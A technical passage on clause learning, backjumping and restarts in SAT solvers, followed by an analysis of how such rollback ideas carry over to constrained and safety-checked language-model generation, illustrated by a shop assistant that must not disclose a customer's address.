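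Recording dead ends also puts a theoretical limit on how many a solver can reach. For graph-based learning with a fixed variable order, Frost and Dechter show that every dead end produces a different record and that no record contains more than $w^*$ choices. Here $w^*$, called the induced width, measures how densely the constraints connect the variables in that order. With $n$ variables and $k$ values each, the number of dead ends is therefore at most on the order of $(nk)^{w^*}$. This bound is useful if the connections are sparse, but $w^*$ can be nearly as large as $n$.

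### Using the record to steer the search

A learned clause can force a value, as in the worked example, so the solver avoids the failure without first trying the bad combination. A clause with 20 literals can't force a value until 19 of them are false, which is another reason to prefer short records.

Checking thousands of learned clauses after every assignment would be slow, so *Chaff* (Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, 2001) describes a way to skip most of them. For each clause, the solver watches two literals that are not false, and checks the clause again only when one of them becomes false. It then looks for another such literal to watch. If there is none, the other watched literal must be true. The solver doesn't have to update the watched literals when it backtracks.

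Learned clauses also influence which variable the solver decides on next. Chaff introduced a rule for this called VSIDS, short for variable state independent decaying sum:

1. Give every literal a counter that starts at zero.
2. Whenever a clause enters the formula, add one to the counter of each literal in it.
3. At each decision, make true the unassigned literal with the highest counter, breaking ties at random.
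4. From time to time, divide all the counters by a constant.

So learning $\lnot f \lor \lnot b$ raises the counters of $\lnot f$ and $\lnot b$. The division in the last step makes older conflicts count for less, so the solver favors variables involved in recent failures. Moskewicz and colleagues report that the rule made Chaff about ten times faster on the hardest problems without slowing it on easier ones. Counters don't rule out any assignments, so a misleading counter can waste time but, unlike an unsound nogood, can't make the solver miss a solution.

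Phase saving, described in the previous section, records erased values rather than failures. In the worked example, it would lead the solver to make $c$ and $d$ true again after returning to level 1. The technique first appeared in the solver RSat, and Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2007) presented it in *A Lightweight Component Caching Scheme for Satisfiability Solvers*.

### Starting again

A restart erases every decision, but in Chaff the learned clauses stay in the formula unless the solver has deleted them, so the next attempt doesn't simply repeat the last one. Chaff may restart thousands of times on a hard problem, and each time it can revise its earliest decisions using the clauses it has kept.

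Restarts can also help a solver that keeps no record of its failures. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, added random choices to backtracking solvers and ran them up to 10,000 times on the same problem. In one problem, the solver had to complete a partly filled grid so that every symbol appeared once in each row and column. Half the runs finished with at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

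These run times have a heavy tail, meaning that very long runs are much more common than under a normal distribution. If $X$ is the number of backtracks in a run, then for large $x$

$$P(X > x) \approx C x^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. For $\alpha$ below 1, such a distribution has an infinite mean. The estimates for eight combinations of problem and solver ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. A real search is finite, so its mean is too, but a few enormous runs dominate it. Gomes and colleagues explain the long runs by unlucky early choices, after which the solver tries an exponential number of ways to set variables that don't matter.

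Abandoning a run early cuts off this tail. If each run stops after $c$ backtracks and succeeds with probability $p$, the solver needs $1/p$ runs on average, or at most about $c/p$ backtracks in total. On a logistics planning problem, 0.9% of runs succeeded within 16 backtracks, which gives an estimate of about 1,800 backtracks in total. The measured average was 1,861. A limit of 4 raised the average to 147,816 because almost no run succeeded, and a limit of 250 raised it to 13,456 because the solver spent too long on runs that were unlikely to succeed. Near the best limit, restarts reduced the time for this problem from 108 minutes to 95 seconds.

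Satz, the solver in the logistics experiment, did not learn clauses, so its gain came entirely from making fresh random choices. That gain depends on a heavy tail to cut off. Gomes and colleagues found no sign of a heavy tail on a planning problem about stacking blocks, and the time there fell only from 30 minutes to 23. They also found no heavy tails on problems without a solution.

In solvers that do learn, restarts now serve another purpose. Audemard and Simon (2009), in *Predicting Learnt Clauses Quality in Modern SAT Solvers*, observe that such solvers now restart very often, usually after fewer than 1,000 conflicts. With phase saving, a restart tends to return the solver to the same region of the search with its decisions in a new order.

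### The cost of keeping everything

Learned clauses take up memory, but the time spent consulting them is often the tighter limit. In Frost and Dechter's experiments, an average problem with 250 variables produced about 2,600 records, which fitted into less than a megabyte. Dechter's 1990 experiments had recorded only combinations of one or two choices. On problems with 200 variables, Frost and Dechter compared recording combinations of up to three choices with recording combinations of any size. Removing the limit reduced the average number of dead ends from 1,874 to 1,110, but the solver made about five times as many checks, and the total time was almost the same.

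Audemard and Simon describe SAT solvers that let the number of learned clauses grow exponentially to avoid deleting a good one. On very hard problems, these solvers ran out of memory or slowed down because unit propagation had so many clauses to process. Chaff deleted a clause once more than a set number of its literals, typically 100 to 200, had become unassigned. Later solvers prioritized keeping clauses that had recently taken part in conflicts, although recent use doesn't guarantee future use.

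Audemard and Simon proposed scoring each clause when the solver learns it. The score, called literal block distance, is the number of different decision levels among the clause's literals. The clause $\lnot f \lor \lnot b$ has a distance of 2 because $f$ belongs to level 4 and $b$ to level 1. The idea is that literals from the same level tend to depend on one another and will probably receive values together again, so a clause with hundreds of literals can still be useful if they come from only a few levels. When Audemard and Simon ran the solver MiniSat on a set of competition problems, clauses with a distance of 2 took part in later conflict analyses 1,827 times on average, compared with 136 times for clauses with a distance of 4.

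They then made MiniSat delete half of its learned clauses after 20,000 conflicts and at slightly longer intervals from then on. They tested this schedule and the new score separately and together on 200 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

| Version of MiniSat | Solved, with a solution | Solved, without a solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Frequent deletion, based on recent use | 41 | 33 | 74 |
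| Original schedule, based on block distance | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Frequent deletion, based on block distance | 45 | 37 | 82 |

Deleting clauses frequently helped even with the old measure of usefulness, but only on problems that had a solution. Audemard and Simon suspect it removed clauses the solver needed to prove that the other problems had no solution. With the better score, the solver could delete as many clauses and do better on both kinds of problem. Audemard and Simon built the score and the deletion schedule into a new solver, Glucose, named after the "glue clauses" with a distance of 2.

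### How much each technique contributes

Since these techniques interact, a solver's overall speed doesn't reveal which of them matters most. Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011), in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, switched off parts of MiniSat one at a time. They used 1,000 problems from 12 areas, including circuit testing, planning and software verification, and made ten versions of each by reordering its variables and clauses. Each run had 1,000 seconds:

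| Part switched off | Runs solved, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 9,068 |
| Restarts | 8,653 |
| Watched literals | 8,409 |
| VSIDS | 6,932 |
| Clause learning | 4,837 |

Clause learning made the largest difference, and it helped in all 12 areas. But the version without it also could not jump back, so the 4,231 extra runs solved are the joint effect of recording failures and backtracking further. The VSIDS result also needs care, because the researchers replaced VSIDS with an older rule that picks the literal occurring most often in clauses not yet satisfied. That rule did worse than random choice. VSIDS solved about 1,700 more runs than random choice, which solved 7,325.

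Restarts brought a smaller and less reliable gain. They added 303 solved runs on problems that had a solution and 112 on problems that had none. In term rewriting, however, MiniSat solved fewer runs with restarts (420) than without them (446). Phase saving added 150 solved runs overall. Katebi and colleagues regard it as one of several refinements with a modest effect, which fits the small gain Shaw and Meel measured.

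### What clause learning can prove

Solvers derive learned clauses by resolution, which is also a complete method of proof. If a formula has no solution, some sequence of resolution steps leads from its clauses to the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. The length of the shortest such proof limits how fast these solvers can be, because every clause they learn comes from resolution steps. Without learning, a solver may have to derive the same clause many times instead of storing it for reuse.

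Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal (2003) showed that clause learning with unlimited restarts is as powerful as general resolution, in which any derived clause can be used any number of times. Their model allowed steps that real solvers don't take, such as assigning the same variable more than once. Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2014), in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution*, credit Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche with removing the need for such steps. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche's 2009 theorem covers solvers that restart and learn clauses with exactly one variable from the latest decision level, such as $\lnot f \lor \lnot b$. For any resolution proof that a formula has no solution, some run of the solver reaches the same conclusion in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the length of the proof. In 2020, C. Li and colleagues still listed as an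 open question whether this holds without restarts.

The theorem establishes that a short run exists, but not how to find it. It assumes that the solver makes ideal decisions, and earlier results by Alekhnovich and Razborov indicate that no solver can match general resolution efficiently without some such help. Even with ideal decisions, clause learning takes exponential time on formulas whose shortest resolution proofs are exponentially long.

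Atserias and colleagues proved a weaker result without ideal decisions. Their solver picks variables and values at random and restarts after every conflict. Suppose that a formula with $n$ variables has a resolution proof in which no clause contains more than $k$ literals. With probability at least one half, the solver then detects that the formula has no solution within

$$O\bigl(k^2 \ln(kn)\, n^{2k+1}\bigr)$$

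conflicts. For fixed $k$ this is polynomial, but with 1,000 variables and $k = 2$ the last factor alone is $10^{15}$. The solver may never learn the clauses of the short proof. What the researchers show is that it eventually behaves under unit propagation as if it had learned them.

Their analysis assumes that the solver never deletes a learned clause, but practical solvers delete them all the time. They think some such assumption is necessary, because Nordström showed that certain proofs built from short clauses require a solver to keep many clauses at once. They also cite Ben-Sasson and Johannsen's result that learning only short clauses is provably weaker in general than learning clauses of any length. A limit on length like the one Frost and Dechter tried may therefore save time on each step but, on some problems, prevent the solver from finding the shortest proofs.

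## What changes when the search is over generated text

A half-written response looks much like a half-finished timetable. The software has fixed some of the tokens and can still choose the rest. Régin, De Maria and Bonlarron (2024), in *Combining Constraint Programming Reasoning with Large Language Model Predictions*, took the likeness literally. They gave a constraint solver one variable for each word of a sentence and let a language model propose the possible values. With tokens in place of words, the solver's terms carry over to the shop's response as follows:

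| In a solver | In generated text | In the shop's response |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | A position in the response | Position 32 |
| Value | The token at that position | The house number |
| Decision | A token that the software draws from the model's distribution | The first word of the promise |
| Conflict | A violation that the checker flags | The flag at token 35 |
| Nogood | A forbidden pattern | The address as the database spells it |

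Token positions make poor variables. Talk 1 is the same talk wherever the solver puts the others, but position 32 holds the house number only because of the 31 tokens before it. If the greeting were one token shorter, the number would land at position 31, and a rule against it at position 32 would not block it. A useful record therefore has to describe the content regardless of its position.

A flagged violation also differs from a dead end. Talk 5 was a dead end because every possible time had failed. At position 35 only one token has failed, so a solver would try the next one. A full stop there would pass a matcher that searches for the complete address, but the reader would still get the house number and most of the street name.

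A ban on the address string is sound in the solver's sense because it excludes no acceptable responses, but it doesn't block paraphrases of the address. A ban on the promise is unsound because it also excludes some acceptable responses. SAT solvers use resolution to derive more general clauses, but no comparable rule derives the paraphrases of an address from the address itself.

### Every earlier token has some influence

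In the worked SAT example, no arrow led from decisions $c$ and $d$ to the conflict, which proved that they played no part in it. Generated text doesn't allow such a proof, because the model computes each distribution from the whole prefix, so an implication graph for the response would need an arrow from every token to every later one. Both the greeting and the promise would have arrows to the house number. The violating span includes neither, although the model might never have started on the address without the promise.

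Some of these influences are surely tiny. Measuring how much the greeting matters would require replacing it, having the model continue the response many times, and comparing the rates of disclosure. This test can show that the greeting makes little difference, but not that it makes none.

This dependence also undermines dynamic backtracking. Ginsberg's solver could move talk 1 and leave talks 2 and 4 alone because the constraints guaranteed they still fitted. The shop's software could rewrite the promise and keep the account details after it, but the result might be text the model would rarely write. Botta and colleagues found signs that unfamiliar prefixes cause a model to make mistakes, so after erasing tokens, their algorithm refills the gap with the most probable ones, which improved accuracy in their tests.

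### A safe ending almost always exists

When a variable has no values left, conflict-directed backjumping traces the conflict to an earlier variable. The shop's assistant rarely reaches that state because it can stop and apologize at almost any point in a response. If the software backtracks only when no allowed continuation remains, it won't go back until the disclosure is complete.

Dead ends do occur under rules about form, such as an exact length, and when the software shortens the list of values. Régin and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence that must not contain the letter "e". After "A", the model proposes "man", "house" and "boy". The solver removes "house" and tries "boy", finds no usable word for the next position, and goes back to try "man". But the model had offered only a few words at each step, and many others could have followed "A boy", so a nogood against "A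 boy" would be sound only for those short lists.

For most safety rules, then, prefixes differ in how likely the model is to finish safely. The value of a prefix $s$ is

$$V(s) = P(\text{the finished response complies} \mid s)$$

when the model writes on from $s$. Suppose that the shop's response has these values:

| Prefix ends after | Value |
|---|---|
| Token 9, the greeting | 0.90 |
| Token 18, the promise | 0.35 |
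| Token 31, the harmless details | 0.30 |
| Token 32, the house number | 0.05 |
| Token 35, the whole address | 0 |

In their experiments, Botta and colleagues replaced their idealised yes-or-no verifier with a trained one that returns a number between 0 and 1. They interpret this number as the probability that a valid ending exists, whereas $V$ is the probability that this particular model will write one.

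### Unique implication points single nothing out

A SAT solver condenses a conflict by looking for a literal that lies on every path through its implication graph from the latest decision to the conflict. If the nodes of the graph are prefixes of the response, they form a single chain, so every prefix lies on every path. The prefix closest to the conflict always ends one token before the flag, so following the solver's rule would mean erasing one token regardless of what went wrong. If the nodes are tokens, arrows run directly from earlier tokens to later ones, so a path can skip any token in between and only the starting token lies on every path.

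Probabilities separate the candidates. In the table, the value falls by 0.55 over the promise, by only 0.05 over the next thirteen tokens of account details, and by 0.25 at the house number.

### Uncertain verdicts and a fixed order

A checker's flag may be a false alarm, unlike a conflict in a SAT solver, which is certain. A system that records a false alarm as a nogood bans harmless text from then on.

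Missed violations matter more the more often the system tries again. Suppose that the checker misses a fraction $m$ of disclosures, independently each time, and never raises a false alarm. If the software keeps returning to a prefix with value $v$ until a response passes, the chance that the accepted response contains a disclosure is

$$\frac{(1-v)\,m}{v+(1-v)\,m}$$

With $m$ at 5%, this is about 10% for a return to token 31 and about 0.6% for a return to token 9. The gap would be smaller if the model kept writing the address in the same words, since a checker that caught it once would probably catch it again. Still, the gap is a reason to go back further than the latest culprit. A solver with exact checks has no such reason, because its result is as reliable after a hundred attempts as after one.

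Solvers can also choose which variable to settle next, for instance the one with the fewest remaining values. A typical language model writes from left to right, so the shop's software can't settle the sensitive part of the response first and have the model write the greeting afterwards.

### Following the odds back

A looser form of conflict analysis still applies despite these differences. It relies on a distinction between tokens that resemble decisions and tokens that resemble deductions. Once the model has written the house number, the street name follows almost automatically, much as $g$ followed from $f$ in the SAT example. The first word of the promise is more like a decision, because the response could have gone several ways at that point.

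A short calculation supports the comparison. The value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Suppose that the software draws a token with probability $p$, which moves the value from $v$ to $v'$, and let $u$ be the average value after the tokens it might have drawn instead. Then $v = p\,v' + (1-p)\,u$, and so

$$v - v' = (1-p)(u - v')$$

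Since values lie between 0 and 1, the token can't change the value by more than $1-p$. A token with a probability of 99% can lower the chance of a safe ending by at most one percentage point. An uncertain token can lower it much more, but it may also not change it at all. For example, "Hello" and "Hi" could be about equally likely, and the choice between them could have no effect on the address, like decisions $c$ and $d$.

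Conflict analysis then works backward from the flag. The software skips the near-certain tokens, estimates the value before and after each uncertain one, and returns to just before the latest uncertain token that lowered the value substantially. It makes sense to skip tokens 33 to 35 because the model would only write the same street again.

In the shop's response, this walk ends at the house number and returns to token 31, from which 70% of continuations still disclose the address. Backjumping also stops at the latest culprit, but the solver moves further back once that variable runs out of values. Position 32 never runs out of tokens to try, so the software needs another condition for going further back, such as a minimum value for the prefix it returns to. With a minimum of 0.5, it would go back past the end of the promise. From token 9, the model would rarely make the promise again, since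 the average of 0.90 is possible only if at most about 15% of continuations contain it.

When risk builds up gradually, the walk finds no single token responsible. For example, a reply might drift from the latest order to its delivery, then to the neighborhood and the front door, while the value falls from 0.90 to 0.10 over 100 tokens in steps of 0.008. Setting a minimum value would still produce a rollback point, but a slightly different minimum would produce another that is just as defensible. If the customer's own request makes disclosure likely, the value is low from the first token, and going back to the start doesn't raise it.

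People who debug AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, similarly need to find the step that caused a failure. *DeFA* (2026) describes a system that graphs how an error spread. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, compares two rankings at step 16 and reports a count at step 19. A language model picks step 16 as the cause after considering whether a correct alternative was possible there and would have led to success. *FALAT* (2026) has a model sort steps into root causes, steps that pass an error on, symptoms, and contributing steps that would not have caused the failure alone. Both methods imitate an implication graph, but they rely on a model's judgment, whereas a solver has a record of its own deductions.

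A model's judgment of where a response went wrong can be a poor guide to where the odds of success fell. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from intermediate points of failed programming tasks and estimated the chance of success from each. The chance did not drop at 66% of the steps that four leading language models had labeled as the first mistake. This figure may not carry over to safety violations, because an agent can sometimes repair a programming error later but cannot take back an address it has disclosed. Still, it suggests measuring the odds before trusting a model's judgment.

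### Constraint programming joined to language models

Régin and colleagues built a system called GenCP. At each position, the language model proposes its most probable words and a solver removes those that break a constraint. If none remain, the solver returns to an earlier saved state. They compared GenCP with beam search, which extends a fixed number of promising sentences in parallel. One task was to write a sentence of exactly 82 characters. Beam search, keeping 50 sentences at a time, produced one valid sentence and 109 invalid outputs in 1,123 seconds. GenCP found a valid sentence in 47 seconds after 13 backtracks.

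GenCP can also jump back to a word position set by the user and erase everything after it. The jump is meant to make successive sentences less alike, and it involves no analysis of the failure. It still helped GenCP find more valid sentences. In 1,123 seconds, GenCP found 11 when it jumped back to the sixth word and two without the jump.

Text can satisfy every constraint and still not make sense. Régin and colleagues illustrate this with an output from a task that fixed the positions of three words: "The most soft and comfortable of beach wear is math." A safety system would have the same problem if it searched only for text that satisfies its constraints.

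Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation*, tackled the fixed order. Suppose that a sentence needs two more words and exactly ten more characters. A left-to-right model can't propose the last word until the solver has chosen the one before it, so the solver works through pairs by trial and error. They added BERT, a model that fills in blanks, to preview the words ahead. These are their results for the 82-character sentence:

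| Version of GenCP | Calls to the main model | Backtracks | Valid sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 444 | 375 | 3 |
| With words split into tokens | 456 | 211 | 4 |
| With tokens and preview | 359 | 170 | 10 |

On a two-sentence task, the preview raised the number of valid outputs from three to six, but also raised the number of backtracks from 136 to 193. Previewing more than two words reduced the number of solutions found in the same time. Bonlarron and colleagues also warn that exhaustive search can push the model into improbable text, and suggest backtracking whenever the likelihood of the text falls below a threshold.

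*Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Previti, Vandikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates decisions from deductions exactly. The system fills in forms whose fields must satisfy logical rules. Before each field, a solver works out which values can still lead to a valid form. If only one is left, the system enters it without calling the language model. In the median problem, the system filled 51% of the fields this way.

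A second version backtracks when the model judges that none of the remaining values suits the user's request. Suppose the user wants a laptop with a standard battery. The rules require at least 16 GB of memory for an i7 processor, and an extended battery for that much memory. If the system has chosen an i7, 16 GB, a graphics card and a hard disk, only the extended battery remains. The model rejects it, so the system bans that battery and removes choices, latest first, until the solver finds that a valid form is possible again. This requires removing the i7, so the system returns to the processor without asking the model to reconsider the disk, graphics or memory. Across 98 test cases, the same model later judged 13 of the resulting forms unsuitable, compared with 92 when the system never backtracked. A different model gave nearly the same counts, 14 and 90.

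This return point resembles a backjump, but the system's record is much less specific than a learned clause. The system bans the rejected values whatever the other fields contain. If the user wanted an extended battery only with a dedicated graphics card, and rejected it once with integrated graphics, the system would rule it out with the dedicated card too. Previti and colleagues accept this because bans on particular combinations could require exponentially many calls to the model.

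*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) errs in the other direction. Its system splits a moderation policy into clauses, such as whether a message is about a group. A solver chooses which clauses should be true, and a language model gets several attempts to write a sample message that fits. If every attempt fails, the solver bans that whole combination. With 20 clauses, two of which can't both be true, the ban removes only one of the $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ combinations that contain the contradiction. The ban may also be unsound, since a few failed attempts don't prove that no message fits.

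### No clause learning for safety yet

No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply clause learning or backjumping to safety violations in generated text. The nearest is probably Agent-C, from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A solver checks each tool call against rules about order, such as a rule that an assistant must confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C erases it back to the start of the tool's name and samples again, with penalties that make the same violation less likely. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C goes back only to the start of that argument. With commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities, it must regenerate the whole call.

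The grammar of a tool call determines these rollback points, and Agent-C doesn't trace which earlier step led to the violation. Tracing is unnecessary for a missing identity check, because the model can write the check in place of the erased call. The penalties make a repeat less likely but don't rule it out, so they work more like Chaff's counters than like learned clauses.

Code generators have similar tools. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) stores the constraint checker's state at every point in a tree of partial programs, and a search method can use that state to decide how far to go back. This could support something like conflict analysis for code, where a parser can identify which bracket or declaration an error depends on. The shop's software has no parser that could connect an address to a promise made 20 tokens earlier.

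## Mathematical results on how far to go back

Without an implication graph, the shop's software has to choose its rollback point based on probabilities. Simple arithmetic can compare a few fixed rollback points, and recent theorems cover systems that score every prefix while the model writes.

### The price of a retry

Suppose the software erases $c$ tokens, has the model write about as many again, and repeats this until a retry is safe. If each retry is safe with probability $p$, this takes $1/p$ retries on average, as with a solver's restarts, so the model writes about $c/p$ tokens on average. If the checker misses a fraction $m$ of violations, it accepts a retry with probability $p + (1-p)m$. The formula in the previous section, with $p$ in place of $v$, then gives the unsafe share of accepted retries.

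The chances in this table are invented. The first and third rows use the values from the previous section. The second row is for a firmer promise that mentions the home address, after which only 2% of continuations from token 31 comply.

| Rollback point | Tokens erased | Chance that a retry is safe | Expected tokens, if the checker misses nothing | Unsafe share, if it misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
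| Just before the address, vague promise | 4 | 30% | 13 | 10% |
| Just before the address, firm promise | 4 | 2% | 200 | 71% |
| Just before the promise | 26 | 90% | 29 | 0.6% |
| The start | 35 | 95% | 37 | 0.3% |

After the vague promise, the short return uses the fewest tokens, and it would still use fewer than going back past the promise as long as at least 14% of retries were safe. However, it lets through far more disclosures. After the firm promise, the short return uses more tokens and also lets through more disclosures. The figure of 200 tokens assumes that the checker catches every disclosure. If it missed 5% of them, the software would stop after about 58 tokens on average, because it would usually accept a disclosure before the model wrote anything safe.

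After the firm promise, trying the short return once before going back to token 9 raises the unsafe share from 0.6% to about 5%, because nearly every text the short return produces is a disclosure and the checker passes one in twenty disclosures. The extra attempt adds only two or three tokens to the expected number generated.

These figures assume independent retries and no false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 10% would increase the computation required by about a tenth and barely change the last column. The assumption that the software has the correct value of $p$ matters more.

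### What repetition cannot fix

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem in programming, where a system can generate programs until one passes a set of tests. They used the original tests of two benchmarks as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Resampling doesn't make a wrong program less likely to pass the tests, so the accuracy of accepted programs has a limit that more attempts can't raise. Weaker models had lower limits, and many of them could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

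They also found that accepted programs were more often wrong the more attempts it had taken to get them. The attempts are independent, but the tasks differ in difficulty, and a rejection is evidence that the task is a hard one. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task. With the parameters they measured for the model Llama 3.1 8B, an attempt succeeds on 87% of easy tasks and 13% of hard ones, and the tests catch 75% of wrong programs. Their formulas then give these chances for each attempt, provided that the tests rejected all earlier ones:

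| Attempt | Task is easy | Program is correct | Program is wrong but passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models examined this way. If the harm is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

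Prefixes differ in the same way as tasks. The shop's software can't detect whether the promise is vague or firm, but each flagged retry from token 31 is further evidence that it is firm. Repeated flags are therefore a reason to go back further, even if the checker doesn't identify where the problem started. They are also a reason to give up early in a safety setting, where a disclosure may do much more harm than a refusal.

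A stricter checker can raise the ceiling. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given query, the accuracy of resampling depends only on the model's initial accuracy and on the checker's trade-off between passing unsafe responses and rejecting safe ones. To bring the unsafe share down to 1% with retries from token 31, a safe response must be 4,851 times as likely to pass the checker as an unsafe one after the firm promise, and 231 times as likely after the vague one. With retries from token 9, it need only be 11 times as likely. Going back further can therefore make up for a mediocre checker.

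Small trials are a poor guide to accuracy at a stricter threshold. Dorner and colleagues show that two checkers can produce identical accuracy when the threshold is lenient and retries are few, but completely different accuracy as the threshold tightens. Without further assumptions about the checker, that accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. They confirmed the general pattern with Qwen and Llama models on school-level and competition mathematics.

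Resampling from a bad prefix also produces unusual text. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) measures how many times more likely the accepted responses are than they were under the model alone. For plain resampling, this factor equals the expected number of attempts. It is about 1.1 for a return to token 9 and 14 for a return to token 31, after the firm promise, where the software accepts only a small fraction of the responses the model would write.

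### What a process verifier saves

So far the checker has evaluated only finished retries. Botta and colleagues study how a system benefits from a process verifier that evaluates every prefix, and they begin with tasks that are intractable without one.

Their first theorem concerns strings of $D$ zeros and ones that must contain an even number of ones. The model picks the first $D-1$ digits by fair coin flips. It then picks the last digit to make the number of ones odd, unless the first $D-1$ digits match one secret string, in which case it makes the number even. Querying the model with any other string of $D-1$ digits reveals only that this string is not the secret one. An algorithm therefore needs on the order of $2^{D-1}$ queries, or about 17 billion for a string as long as the shop's response.

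The second theorem uses a simple model and a hard constraint. Each digit determines whether to include one of $D$ given numbers, and the included numbers must add up to a given total. Checking a finished string only requires adding the included numbers, but finding a valid string is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP.

An ideal process verifier would make this second task easy, since the algorithm could test both options for each digit and keep one that the verifier accepts. But the verifier would have to determine whether a partial selection can still reach the total, which is the same hard problem. In the first task, the idealised verifier that Botta and colleagues define wouldn't help. It would accept every prefix shorter than $D$, because any such prefix can be completed to a string with an even number of ones. The algorithm would need the value of each prefix,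 which also depends on what the model is going to write. This value is zero for every prefix that departs from the secret string, so it would reveal the first wrong digit immediately.

The gain is clearest in the paper's simplest example, where the model writes $D$ random binary digits and only the all-zero string is permitted. Writing whole strings until one passes takes $2^D$ attempts on average, each with $D$ calls to the model, or $2^D \cdot D$ calls in total. With a perfect process verifier, the algorithm can reject each wrong digit as soon as it appears, so it needs two calls per digit on average, or $2D$ in total. For $D = 20$, that means 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

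Savings this large require a constraint that almost all of the model's text violates. For a rule like the shop's, which 95% of fresh responses follow, a process verifier mainly saves the work of continuing a response after it has gone wrong.

### Why token-by-token rejection distorts the text

The shortest possible rollback, erasing one token whenever the verifier rejects it, yields permitted text but in the wrong proportions. Botta and colleagues show this with random binary strings that must contain at least one zero. For three digits, seven of the eight strings are permitted, and since the model gives them equal probability, each should come up one time in seven. The verifier accepts every prefix of one or two digits because a zero can still follow. After 11, it rejects a third 1, so the string always ends in 0. The string 110 therefore comes up one time in four, and each of the other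 six one time in eight.

The distortion arises because the verifier checks only whether a good ending exists, not how many there are. The prefix 11 has lost half its possible endings but keeps its full share of the probability. In the shop's case, suppose the model makes the vague promise in 10% of responses from token 9. The value is 0.90 before the promise and 0.35 after it, so the promise should appear in only $0.10 \cdot 0.35 / 0.90$, or about 4%, of compliant responses. With token-by-token rejection, it still appears in 10%, and the rejections then have to steer the model away from the address it was about to write.

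Any short rollback has this tendency to some degree because it keeps the opening the model already wrote. Restarting from the beginning avoids it. If the checker is exact, the accepted responses then follow the model's own distribution with the violations removed.

A system can also get the right proportions without any restarts if it knows the value of every prefix. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the model's probability for token $a$ after prefix $s$. The system draws each next token with probability proportional to

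$$\pi(a \mid s)\, V(sa)$$

where $sa$ is the prefix with $a$ added. An opening that leaves few good endings now comes up less often from the start. Exact values are usually out of reach, however, so in practice a system has to use a trained estimate, $\hat V$.

### Small errors and late scores

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how this token-by-token method fails when the estimates are slightly wrong.

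The first error grows with the length of the text. Suppose the model writes a random string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the constraint forbids *c*. Among the permitted strings, *a* and *b* should be equally common. The verifier is correct except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. The system then writes *a* with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$, which is 52.4% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A string of 10,000 letters would then contain about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, with a standard deviation of only 50. Almost all of the system's strings would therefore be atypical of the target distribution, even though they all satisfy the constraint. In general, the distance between the two distributions grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ for a string of length $H$, until it reaches its maximum.

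In the second example, the model generates random zeros and ones, and about 73% of the digits should be ones under the target distribution. The verifier's score correctly reflects every digit except the newest. A new 0 and a new 1 therefore get the same score, and the system keeps choosing them with equal probability. One position later, the score shows whether the last digit was a good choice, but a system that only moves forward can't use that information. Safety checkers often have a similar delay.

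### A random walk over prefixes

The algorithm Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, lets the system act on late information by going back. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree. The empty response is the root, each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, called its children, and finished responses of $H$ tokens are the leaves. The prefix one token shorter is the parent. VGB moves around this tree as follows:

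1. Start at the empty response.
2. At each step, stay put with probability one half.
3. Otherwise, give the parent of the current prefix $s$ the weight $\hat V(s)$ and each child $sa$ the weight $\pi(a \mid s)\,\hat V(sa)$. Move to one of them with probability proportional to its weight.
4. After a set number of steps, return the current prefix if it is a finished response. If it isn't, run the walk again.

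The weights for the children are the same as in the forward-only method. Adding the parent to the list is the only real change.

The shop's response has a value of 0.30 at token 31. If the house number has a probability of 70% there and a value of 0.05 as before, the other tokens must lead to a safe ending 88% of the time on average. With exact scores, the parent has a weight of about 0.30, the house number $0.70 \cdot 0.05 = 0.035$, and the other tokens 0.265 in total. When the walk moves, it goes back with probability 50%, adds a token other than the house number with probability 44%, and adds the house number with probability 6%. It never completes the address, because the prefix that would do so has a value of zero and therefore a weight of zero.

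When the scores are exact, a prefix's value equals its expected value after the next token, so the children's weights add up to the weight of the parent. This is why the walk has an even chance of going back. Exact scores thus keep the walk out of bad prefixes, but they don't make it leave a bad prefix any faster than a good one.

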